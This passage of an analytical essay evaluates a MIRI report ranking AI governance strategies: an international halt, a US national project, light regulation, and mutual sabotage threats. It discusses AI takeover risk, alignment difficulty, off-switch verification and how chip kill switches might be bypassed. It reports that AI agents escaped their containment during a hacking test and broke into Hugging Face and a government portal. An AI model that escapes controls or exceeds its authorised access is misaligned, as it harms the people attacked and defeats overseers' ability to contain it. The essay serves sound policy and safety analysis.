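The inputs are one analyst's judgements, so the result is no more precise than they are. It covers only whether this kind of restraint takes hold, and Delaney leaves open whether the restraint would last for years. Other countries matter too, and Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it has less hope of catching up in AI.

### The case for resilience instead

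Some critics question whether superintelligence would let one country suddenly dominate others. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the gap between countries may stay small, or that nuclear forces may survive even against a more advanced opponent. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment when one country can dominate another. He thinks a series of separate emergencies, such as terrorist attacks and AI systems escaping control, is the more likely danger.

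He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also gather better intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related disasters. RAND later published a related plan, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which also seeks to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

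Mazarr's approach is close to the opposite of MAIM, because he would disperse, conceal and defend the facilities that MAIM would leave exposed. His approach gives both governments less reason to panic if AI advances slowly, but it makes a dangerous project harder for outsiders to find and stop if an intelligence recursion is possible. Amodei's description of AI speeding up AI research is some evidence against relying on a slow transition, although faster research alone doesn't prove that one country will gain decisive power.

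### How the remedies lead towards an Off Switch

Barnett and Scher look to arms control for ways to make mutual restraint more stable. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, countries allowed reconnaissance flights over their territory so that others could check their military activities. Similar access to AI projects would shorten detection time.

Countries could also lengthen breakout time by giving up equipment. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required members to shrink their fleets, partly by destroying ships, and the START treaties cut nuclear arsenals. The AI equivalent would be to dismantle data centres and chip factories. If some AI systems could already automate research, governments might have to delete them and return to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that every copy was gone.

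The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could similarly ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, where rivals could not see or reach them. They want countries to agree early not to develop AI in secret, since tracking every AI chip will be harder after some have disappeared.

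These treaties show that rivals will sometimes accept inspection and even destroy their own weapons, but such arrangements can end when a member withdraws. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002 and from Open Skies in 2020. A country that left an AI agreement might need only months to gain a dangerous lead.

With such changes, Threat of Sabotage would look much like an Off Switch. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory. He recommends red lines around making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than a model's abilities. But countries would have to stop well before AI became dangerous and wait longer for some of its benefits.

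MAIM and MIRI's proposed halt are closer than the argument might suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation, and say that wary governments won't accept a halt unless they can detect and prevent cheating. MIRI's proposed halt also ultimately relies on force, since the later draft agreement allows attacks on a rogue project as a last resort. The two sides differ more over when to set a limit and whether governments can agree on it before they start threatening each other.

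### What deterrence leaves unsolved

Removing the fear of a rival's military dominance wouldn't make superintelligence safe. Barnett and Scher imagine the United States and China credibly promising not to seek a decisive advantage over each other. Companies in both countries might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. That race would probably be less reckless than a military one, but it could still produce a system that nobody could control.

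MAIM addresses part of this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja oppose an intelligence recursion partly because people would have little oversight of AI systems that design their own successors. Preventing one would give researchers more time, but they would still have to use it to solve alignment, and governments would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded before letting development continue.

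## How the report ranks the halt first

In a table, Barnett and Scher rate each of the four paths low, mid or high for each of the four kinds of catastrophe.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

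The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they say follow mainly from their descriptions of the paths. They attach no probabilities to the three levels and give no rule for turning an argument into a "mid" or a "high". Their glossary defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a "mid" could mean a fairly likely disaster or a rare but terrible one.

### What follows if the ratings are right

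Anyone who accepts all 16 ratings has to put the Halt first. It is rated less risky than the US National Project on everything except misuse, where they tie, and less risky than Light-Touch on everything except lock-in, where they also tie. Threat of Sabotage matches the Halt on misuse and lock-in but is rated worse on loss of control and war.

Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one option is at least as good as another in every respect and better in at least one. The reader therefore doesn't have to decide whether a permanent dictatorship is worse than a world war, because no set of weights puts a rival ahead of the Halt. A rival can tie only if the reader gives no weight to the risks on which the Halt does better.

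Threat of Sabotage dominates the US National Project in the same way, with lower ratings for loss of control and lock-in and the same ratings for misuse and war. So a reader who trusts the table but thinks a Halt is impossible should prefer mutual threats of sabotage to an American race for superintelligence.

Light-Touch has no fixed place in the order because its rank depends on how much each risk matters to the reader. It carries more risk of misuse than the US National Project but less risk of war and lock-in. Compared with Threat of Sabotage, it carries more risk of loss of control and misuse but less risk of war.

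The table leaves those weights to the reader. In the online discussion of Barnett and Scher's report, a reader complained that the table mixes catastrophes with extinction. One author suggested in response that people who care most about the long-term future should probably treat loss of control as the worst outcome, followed perhaps by lock-in, and then by misuse and war.

Some invented numbers show what that order implies. Suppose that low counts as 0, mid as 1 and high as 2, and that the weights are 4 for loss of control, 2 for lock-in and 1 each for misuse and war. A lower score is better. The Halt then scores 2, Threat of Sabotage 8, Light-Touch 13 and the US National Project 14.

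Threat of Sabotage is fairly secure in second place. On any common scale, it finishes ahead of Light-Touch as long as misuse gets some weight and loss of control gets at least as much as war. The order of the last two is much less certain. If a "mid" counts as 1.5, Light-Touch rises to 14.5 and falls behind the US National Project, which stays at 14. That adjustment is plausible, since MIRI's 2026 summary says only that Light-Touch may carry a "slightly lower" risk of war and lock-in than the US National Project.

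Barnett and Scher also conclude that all three rivals to the Halt are unacceptably dangerous. A ranking can't establish this, because the second-best option might still be good enough. Each rival has at least one "high" rating and the Halt has none, so a reader could reach the same verdict by rejecting any path with a "high". Barnett and Scher don't state such a rule or say how much risk would be acceptable.

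### A halt achieved and a halt attempted

Barnett and Scher rate the Halt as if countries had already agreed on it and were enforcing it. This is partly because a Halt, by definition, lasts as long as safety requires, so a moratorium that collapsed after two years wouldn't count as one. But they define the US National Project by its aims, and its ratings include the danger that it fails. Its advocates could fairly object that a project that had kept its lead and aligned its systems would also deserve a low rating for loss of control.

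The report lists advantages and drawbacks next to its ratings, and the first drawback of the Halt is "difficult to implement". It credits Light-Touch with being easy to implement and Threat of Sabotage with needing little cooperation. These points don't change the ratings, and the report states elsewhere that it assumes a Halt is feasible.

The report also lists as a drawback that the Halt is "not a complete strategy". A moratorium postpones the question of how to build superintelligence safely, so the Halt's low risk rating for loss of control also depends on what people do when the moratorium ends.

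A government can't choose an achieved Halt. It can only choose to attempt one, and the attempt may fail. Let *H* be the risk of catastrophe if the Halt succeeds, *F* the risk if countries attempt it and fail, and *A* the risk under the best alternative. If the chance of success is *p*, the risk of attempting a Halt is

pH + (1 − p)F.

The attempt is worthwhile if this is less than *A*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even chance of success:

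p = (F − A) / (F − H).

The formula assumes that a failed Halt is more dangerous than a successful one. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10 percent under a successful Halt, 50 percent after a failed attempt and 40 percent under the best alternative. The break-even chance of success is then (50 − 40) / (50 − 10), or 25 percent, and a government should attempt a Halt only if it thinks the chance of success is higher than that.

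The result is sensitive to how much risk remains after a failed attempt. If failure leaves the world no worse off than the alternative, so that *F* is also 40 percent, the break-even chance of success drops to zero. If failure raises the risk to 70 percent, the break-even chance is 50 percent.

The result is just as sensitive to how dangerous the alternative is. With *F* back at 50 percent and *A* at 20 percent, the Halt needs a 75 percent chance of success, and if *A* is 10 percent or less, the attempt can't reduce the risk at all. So two people who agree on the odds of a treaty can still disagree about whether to seek one.

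For comparison with these invented figures, Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A, the most demanding, to 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. His plans are not the report's paths, and a takeover is only one of the report's four catastrophes. But if *H* were 7 percent and *A* were 75 percent, a Halt would need only about a 13 percent chance of success, even if failure raised the risk to 85 percent.

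Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D rather than having everyone work on the safest plan. Plans C and D ask for less than Plan A and rely heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Even the best plan can be a poor use of effort if it is unlikely to happen. Barnett and Scher accept this general point, since they say their focus on the Halt reflects both how likely the scenarios are and how much good their work could do in each, but the table contains only the risks.

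Uncertainty about success also makes the weighting of risks matter again. An achieved Halt ranks first without any judgement of how bad each catastrophe is, but an attempted Halt may not, because a collapsed treaty might increase the risk of war and still leave behind controls that make misuse harder. The break-even formula combines the four risks into one number, which requires that judgement.

### How many ways a halt could come about

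An outside essay, *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, interprets the report as also making an argument about likelihood of success. In this interpretation, the Halt ranks first because it depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. The essay acknowledges that Barnett and Scher don't phrase it this way.

A Halt can be much more likely when several routes lead to it. Countries might build an Off Switch early, agree to stop after a warning shot, or turn to a Halt when a national project frightens its own leaders. If each route had a 10 percent chance of working and the three were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, just above the break-even point in the first example.

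The three routes to a Halt are not fully independent, though, because they all fail if the leaders of rival powers never become convinced that the danger is real. The routes also aren't equally safe, since a world that reaches a Halt through a national project has already gone through part of the race. And a strategy with few conditions can still be unlikely to succeed if one of them is agreement between the United States and China.

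### How an off switch is meant to make failure cheaper

A failed Halt could be worse than no attempt. Cautious countries might stop while a less cautious one carried on in secret and took the lead. The treaty's members might go to war over a suspected violation. If the agreement broke down, the race could resume among governments that trusted each other even less.

Barnett and Scher's answer is to build the Off Switch first. Building it doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI, so a country loses little of its position if the negotiations fail. If political will for a Halt never appears, the world stays on its old path, but with better security, emergency plans and some knowledge of where the chips are. In the formula, *F* stays close to *A* and might fall below it, in which case the attempt would be worth making whatever its chance of success.

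Preparation should also raise *p*. Barnett and colleagues warn that without significant effort now, halting later will be difficult even if governments want to. A government that tried to improvise a Halt during an emergency would be less likely to succeed and would face worse consequences if it failed.

The chance of success therefore depends partly on what governments do. In the discussion of Barnett and Scher's report, a reader asked why a long pause was viable if a single actor could break it. One of the authors replied that this depends on how many actors could do something dangerous, how hard it would be and how easily others could detect it.

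Some of the preparation for an Off Switch carries risks. Barnett and Scher ask how to concentrate more AI development in the United States, which would leave fewer projects elsewhere to stop. Their examples include tight export controls and subsidies for American AI, and they acknowledge that some such measures may speed AI up. Beijing could also see subsidies as the start of a race. If building the Off Switch provokes the competition it is supposed to end, it won't keep *F* low.

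The argument also supports the Off Switch more strongly than the Halt. Once countries stop, they give up part of their lead and have to enforce the ban on others, and they again stand to lose if the halt fails. A working switch would reduce that loss, though not eliminate it, because they could detect cheating and respond sooner.

### The risk of lock-in

The Halt gets a low rating for every risk except lock-in. In its defence, Barnett and Scher first argue that they see no credible, safe route through superintelligence without some coordinated control over AI development, mainly because they don't expect defensive technology always to be sufficient. If they are right, people can't avoid central control by rejecting a Halt, and can only influence who holds that control and how they get it.

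MIRI therefore prefers an off switch that many countries build together to one that a victor imposes. Before anyone wins the race, each government can refuse inspections unless its rivals accept them too. A winner could write the rules for everyone else and exempt itself.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that acting early might mean less control in total, because narrower oversight now could spare people heavier intrusion later. They concede that their measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI.

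The counter-argument is that someone can seize any central control, however many countries helped design it. The officials running an Off Switch would know where every large data centre was and could shut any of them down. A faction that captured their organisation could turn off everyone else's machines, keep its own running, and build superintelligence without competition. It would then hold much the same power as the winner of a race.

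A long Halt gives such a faction more opportunities. If the chance of a takeover were 1 percent every year, the total chance would be about 10 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty. These figures are also invented, but a moratorium that lasts for decades clearly needs better protection than an emergency shutdown.

Barnett and Scher warn that centralised control of compute "poses a major risk of authoritarian control". They ask how to protect the off switch from illegitimate power grabs, from hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other systems. Their suggestions, which are still research topics rather than designs, include mutual deterrence, procedures that require several parties to act together, and trying to teach AI systems shared values.

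Sharing control of a shutdown among several governments involves an awkward choice. If every member must agree before the switch is used, no single government can abuse it, but one government can also block a shutdown that all the others think is urgent. If chips run only while every member keeps approving them, any member can stop a dangerous project, but it can also threaten to shut down the world's computing to get what it wants. If only two governments held such vetoes, each would be protected from the other, but everyone else would have much less protection from both.

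Barnett and Scher have a better reply, which is that a switch would give its holder less power than a superintelligence would. Someone who seized the switch could stop other people's AI projects but would not gain new weapons by doing so, and other countries could still resist with their armies and, in some cases, nuclear forces. Those forces might not protect them from the winner of a race to superintelligence. The reply is weaker if the Halt allows an exception for a single international project to develop advanced AI, because control of that project could be worth far more than control of the switch. Barnett and Scher do not settle what controls would make such a project properly democratic.

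Even without a dictator, a moratorium that nobody ever lifted could cause lock-in, making a harmful condition permanent by denying people the benefits of safe AI. MIRI suggests using the Halt to look for other ways to increase human intelligence and wisdom, such as improving human intelligence directly, emulating whole brains on computers, and developing kinds of AI that are easier to make safe. If one of these worked, progress could continue during a long Halt.

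By April 2026, MIRI was calling the risk of authoritarian lock-in "relatively low" if the international community builds the Off Switch together. The table rates the risk "mid", but MIRI may not have changed its mind. The 2026 wording covers only a jointly built switch, while the 2025 report also discusses halts that countries reach in other ways, including a late change of course by a national project. The 2025 report also said that building an Off Switch and preparing to halt ran "relatively little" risk of authoritarian control.

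Under equal weights and a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the Halt ranks first whether its true rating on lock-in is low or high. If the rating is low, the Halt is safer on lock-in than Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage. If it is high, both are safer than the Halt on lock-in, so the Halt no longer dominates them. It would still have the lowest total risk score, at 2, compared with 4 for Threat of Sabotage and 6 for each of the other two paths. Threat of Sabotage would overtake it only if the weight on lock-in exceeded the weight on loss of control plus twice the weight on war.

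Few people are likely to assign those weights. Someone who fears a world government more than a rogue AI usually also thinks developers can probably keep AI under control, so they would dispute the table's high ratings for loss of control before considering the weights.

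## The assumptions on which the ranking depends

In an appendix, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions they found people most likely to dispute. They say their predictions and plans would change if any of these proved substantially wrong. They give most weight to the feasibility of a Halt, meaning that governments can both agree to one and enforce it.

### Whether governments would agree

The political assumption is that countries can reach enough consensus for a coordinated, long-term Halt. One reason to doubt this is that the better a government understands what AI could do for its economy and army, the less it may want to give AI up.

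People inside the AI companies have moved some way towards Barnett and Scher's position. At the end of July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Barnett and Scher's main request in May 2025 was much the same, although they wanted the means to stop altogether.

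The companies say they can't act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no single laboratory could risk going first. Acting together may be illegal. In September, Amodei's rivals publicly agreed with his call to slow down, and within a week four subscribers to AI services sued. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to give customers slower progress. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them.

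Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on November 30 the executives asked for binding rules. Amodei suggested that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and let the government block a training run or a release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that Amodei's rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply. Whatever their motives, the executives are proposing slower development, and Amodei explicitly rejects a halt.

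President Trump opposes even restrictions much weaker than a halt. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI is "almost completely good" and that he won't allow anyone to stifle it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Congress may be more willing, since Democrats won both houses that month. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that some of them had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member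 votes. Unless many Republicans join them, an American pause will have to wait until there is a different president or Trump changes his mind.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls them the AI dialogue, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans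 should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some of this resembles the first steps of the gradual route that MIRI describes. In the harder steps, each country would limit its own training runs and let the other check that it is complying. That would require the kind of regulation that Trump has just ruled out.

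Barnett and Scher also assume that the US and Chinese governments will both come to take AI seriously, and they seem to be right. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, and Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control and for early-warning and emergency-response systems. But a government can take AI seriously without wanting a Halt. Trump says he opposes international rules because they could hold the United States back in its race with China.

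If the political assumption is wrong, Threat of Sabotage gains the most, because it is second in MIRI's table and needs little cooperation to begin. The news of 2026 makes a Halt look unlikely in the next two years, but it is weaker evidence about the decade after that. Governments might still be right to try for a Halt despite poor odds, since a small chance of success can justify an attempt that would do little harm if it failed.

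### Whether the 2026 incidents were warning shots

Barnett and Scher thought that a warning shot might create the missing political will. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's agents also entered other websites without authorisation, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents, according to Daily Sabah.

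The authors want the response to such an emergency to go beyond patching the particular fault. The AI Kill Switch Act is a good test of this, because Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a very powerful AI system, and fine the company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It is the closest thing to a domestic Off Switch that Congress has considered since the breach. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill as written would probably not have applied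 to it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

Public opinion is easier to misread. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than rogue agents, and the poll question doesn't separate the two. In clearer polling reported by the Center for AI Safety, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. That condition is close to the one for ending a Halt. But people can hold such a view for years without voting on it, and this poll came out before the 2026 incidents,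 so those incidents can't explain the result.

Barnett and Scher had noted that the same evidence often convinces some people and not others, and this happened again. The incidents served as warning shots for some people, helping to convince Amodei and prompting at least one bill. But the president, whose consent an American halt most needs, also heard about them and still opposed new restraints.

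### Whether anyone could enforce it

The technical assumption is that governments can find the relevant chips, see what people are doing with them, and restrict research that would make the chips unnecessary. Critics say that advocates of a moratorium leave out the difficult details. The Center for AI Safety notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this objection to an earlier open letter against superintelligence.

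The most serious difficulty is that algorithms keep improving. Anson Ho and colleagues, who produced the threefold-a-year estimate MIRI relies on, estimate that the required computation halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take only 10²⁴ in about 17 months at the fast end of that range, or in almost four years at the slow end.

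Under the bill, an official would revise the threshold every year and could keep up with either rate if anyone can measure it. Ho's data end in 2023, so they can't show whether AI systems that help with AI research have since made algorithms improve faster. Amodei's account of the past summer suggests they have.

Verification is further along in data centres than in chips. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated data-centre monitoring as technologically ready. This monitoring includes switches that cut off the chips, limits on the connections between them, and external measurements that indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. They gave low ratings to mechanisms built into the chips and to ways of verifying that new chips contain them.

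The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, was somewhat more hopeful. In 2024 it proposed a chip that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would shut it down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that versions of the technology exist but need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A government that wants to cheat has physical possession of the chips and can spend years trying to bypass the mechanism. Countries would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every advanced chip, and it wouldn't help with chips already sold.

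The United States has had trouble keeping track of its chip exports. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips to China, before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce restricted the company's access to American technology only in November 2026. Lau and colleagues also report that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipments of the approved model. If each chip counted as one H100, they would be enough for about 55,000 clusters of the size that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

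These were mostly failures of policy rather than engineering, and governments can correct policy. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, though it would have helped to start before the chips spread.

If governments can't verify a Halt, the case for a US National Project becomes stronger, because countries that complied would leave superintelligence to those that cheated. Threat of Sabotage would also be weaker, because a government has to detect a project before it can sabotage it. Undetected projects would be less of a problem under MIRI's proposed moratorium on chip production, as long as the existing chips remained too few for dangerous AI.

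### How hard alignment is

The Halt differs from the other three paths on loss of control mainly because Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is a hard technical problem. They only outline the argument for this. They expect competition to push companies into deploying highly capable systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They say researchers can't properly inspect what such a system is trying to do, and don't know how to even in principle. They think solving alignment may take decades.

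AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue the opposite in *AI is easy to control* (2023). A developer can read and change every number inside a model, run it repeatedly in invented situations, and train it directly on how it behaves. Nobody can do this to a child or an employee, yet most people turn out tolerably well. Belrose and Pope also expect models to learn human values early in training, because those values appear in so much of what people write.

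Aschenbrenner's optimism depends more on using one generation of AI to help align the next. Checking work is often easier than producing it, so people with AI assistants may be able to supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves. Those systems could then do the research needed to align their successors.

Both arguments rely on assumptions they don't establish. Being able to read a model's weights isn't the same as understanding them, just as a complete list of the connections in a brain wouldn't tell you whether its owner was lying. Training on behaviour helps if good behaviour reflects good motives, which is disputed. Aschenbrenner's approach fails if an assistant is misaligned and people can't tell. MIRI's argument also has a gap, because the fact that nobody knows how to inspect a system's goals doesn't show that the goals will be bad. Current methods might produce acceptable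 goals without anyone being able to prove it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI overhauled how it responds to dangerous behaviour by its agents. According to Axios, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An optimist can point out that OpenAI learned from the failure. But the agents had escaped the controls meant to contain them, and staying within set limits is a fairly basic form of obedience. The breach provides little evidence about the failure that worries MIRI most, in which a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

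Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first, and that no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei would extend the delay if he were disappointed with progress by January.

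A six-week delay is sensible if alignment is ordinary, difficult engineering, but far too short if alignment takes decades. The two estimates don't quite conflict, because Anthropic is deciding whether to train one more model, while MIRI is asking when anyone may build superintelligence. Still, a company that keeps deciding one more model is safe enough will eventually build superintelligence. Anthropic's staff may be less confident than its schedule suggests. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

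Altman and Brockman raise a further difficulty for the optimists, warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, solving alignment in the usual sense wouldn't be enough to end a Halt.

If alignment turns out to be easy, though, every path deserves a low rating for loss of control. The Halt would still have the best or equal-best rating on every risk. If the four risks count equally and low, mid and high are worth 0, 1 and 2, the Halt scores 1, Threat of Sabotage 3, and the US National Project and Light-Touch 4 each. But most of the reason for halting would be gone, and the Halt, which is supposed to last as long as safety requires, could be much shorter. Years without better medicines would seem a lot to give up for a modest reduction in the other risks. The case for Light-Touch would strengthen most,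 because it delivers the benefits soonest without putting them all in the hands of one government.

Barnett and Scher also assume that the other paths are difficult to make much safer. Amodei's proposals challenge this assumption, since a compulsory wait between models, inspectors inside the companies and a power to block training might remove a good part of the danger while leaving AI in private hands. With these measures, the path would no longer be Light-Touch as they describe it, and much of the machinery could also be used for an Off Switch. Whether the measures would make development safe enough depends again on how hard alignment is. Ninety days between models is plenty of time to check for known faults, but not to develop whatever science alignment still lacks.

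### Whether anyone wins a race

Barnett and Scher write that the outcome would be similarly bad whether China or the United States built superintelligence first, because the system would probably be misaligned and would kill everyone in either case. Advocates of racing assume that the winner keeps control, so for them it matters enormously who wins.

The disagreement is largely about alignment again, and some arithmetic shows how far it reaches. Let *m* be the chance that superintelligence escapes its builder's control, and *w* the chance that the United States builds it first. Suppose also that a Chinese victory would be just as bad as extinction, which is more than most advocates of racing would claim. The chance of a terrible outcome is then

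m + (1 − m)(1 − w).

Suppose, with invented figures, that racing raises *w* from 50 to 70 percent. If *m* is 10 percent without a race, racing is worthwhile unless it raises *m* above about 36 percent. If *m* is already 90 percent, raising it to about 93 percent cancels the benefit. So if Barnett and Scher are right that misalignment is very likely, even if it isn't certain, a small loss of caution outweighs a much better chance of winning.

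Their claim is weakest if alignment is of middling difficulty, so that only a careful developer would succeed. It would then matter who came first, even to someone who didn't care which country ruled the world. Amodei seems to hold something like this view, since he wants a large democratic lead partly so that the leaders can slow down without falling behind. If he is right, the case for a US National Project is stronger, provided that the project uses its lead to work on safety rather than using all of it to stay ahead.

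### War and decisive advantage

The authors expect that the United States might try for a decisive strategic advantage if it could, and that China might threaten war if it found out. They assume that such an advantage requires advanced AI but is attainable enough that the US National Project could work. Bauschard and Mazarr doubt that a lead in AI would result in domination.

Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. The White House said in December that recent discoveries of this kind posed no immediate and widespread threat, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers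 of AI accord on Thursday* reports. A practical version of the attack could give a government access to many of its rivals' secrets. That would be a great advantage in a crisis, but it wouldn't destroy military forces such as submarines.

If no country can gain a decisive advantage, the US National Project loses its purpose and China has less reason to attack it. Light-Touch becomes more attractive, because companies can compete without either government fearing permanent defeat.

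So far the two governments have fought over AI with trade measures. Washington tightened its chip controls again in November, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Days later Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, and both sides promised a relationship of "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This suggests that the two countries can compete over AI and still have fairly good relations. But MIRI's claim is about what China would do if it saw the United States building superintelligence in order to dominate it, and these events don't test that.

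If China wouldn't fight even then, the risk of war would be lower on the two paths rated high for it, the US National Project and Threat of Sabotage. Threat of Sabotage would then score 2, close to the Halt's 1. But a government unwilling to risk conflict can't make a convincing threat of sabotage, so the restraint that keeps AI capabilities low on that path would disappear. The US National Project would gain more because it could finish its work undisturbed, though it would still have to solve alignment.

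### Timelines

Barnett and Scher assume that superintelligence is possible, that AI capable of catastrophe will probably arrive within years or decades, and that systems will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than ten years. The estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive is easy to defend because it is so broad. Someone who expects it in the 2040s disagrees with many people in the industry but can still accept this assumption.

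The speed of the last stage is more disputed, by Mazarr among others. The employees who signed the July letter were worried about automated AI research, which could make that stage sudden. Their worry deserves some weight because they know what their companies' unreleased systems can do, although they may mistake fast progress on their own work for fast progress everywhere.

A slower transition would especially help Light-Touch. Companies would have more chances to find and correct their mistakes, and the public could prepare defences, though the authors assume these defences will often fall short. It would also leave more time to negotiate the Halt, but chips and efficient training methods would keep spreading. A government with thirty years to act might find the Halt much easier politically but much harder technically than it is now.

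Very short timelines are bad for the Halt, because AI systems might automate most AI research before an Off Switch was ready. They also make the alternatives more dangerous, because companies and a national project would have the same few years to solve alignment.

The table shows which path gains most if each assumption fails while the others hold.

| Assumption | Path that gains if it fails |
|---|---|
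| Governments can agree on a Halt | Threat of Sabotage |
| Governments can enforce a Halt | US National Project |
| Other paths are hard to make much safer | Light-Touch, with stronger rules |
| The US government will take AI seriously | Light-Touch |
| China will respond to American AI development | US National Project |
| Alignment is hard | Light-Touch |
| Defensive technology will often fall short | Light-Touch |
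| No one wins a race to superintelligence | US National Project |
| A decisive strategic advantage is achievable | Light-Touch |
| A bid for dominance could lead to war | US National Project |
| Superintelligence is possible, and may come within decades | Light-Touch |

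## How outside analysts received the comparison

Detailed public responses to Barnett and Scher's report are hard to find. The fullest discussion is a handful of comments under MIRI's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Other researchers have studied the same choices separately, and some reach similar conclusions, but that isn't an endorsement of the report.

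### The discussion on LessWrong

The writer of the longest comment, who had read the summary but not the full report, objected that the table of ratings groups disasters people could recover from with extinction. "War" might mean a conflict with fewer than a million deaths or a nuclear exchange that ends civilisation, and "misuse" might mean a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage or the death of everyone. The commenter also guessed that many national security officials already put the chance of war between the United States and China over the next decade above 10 percent. Such officials may not be moved by a warning that some AI policy carries an unacceptable risk of war.

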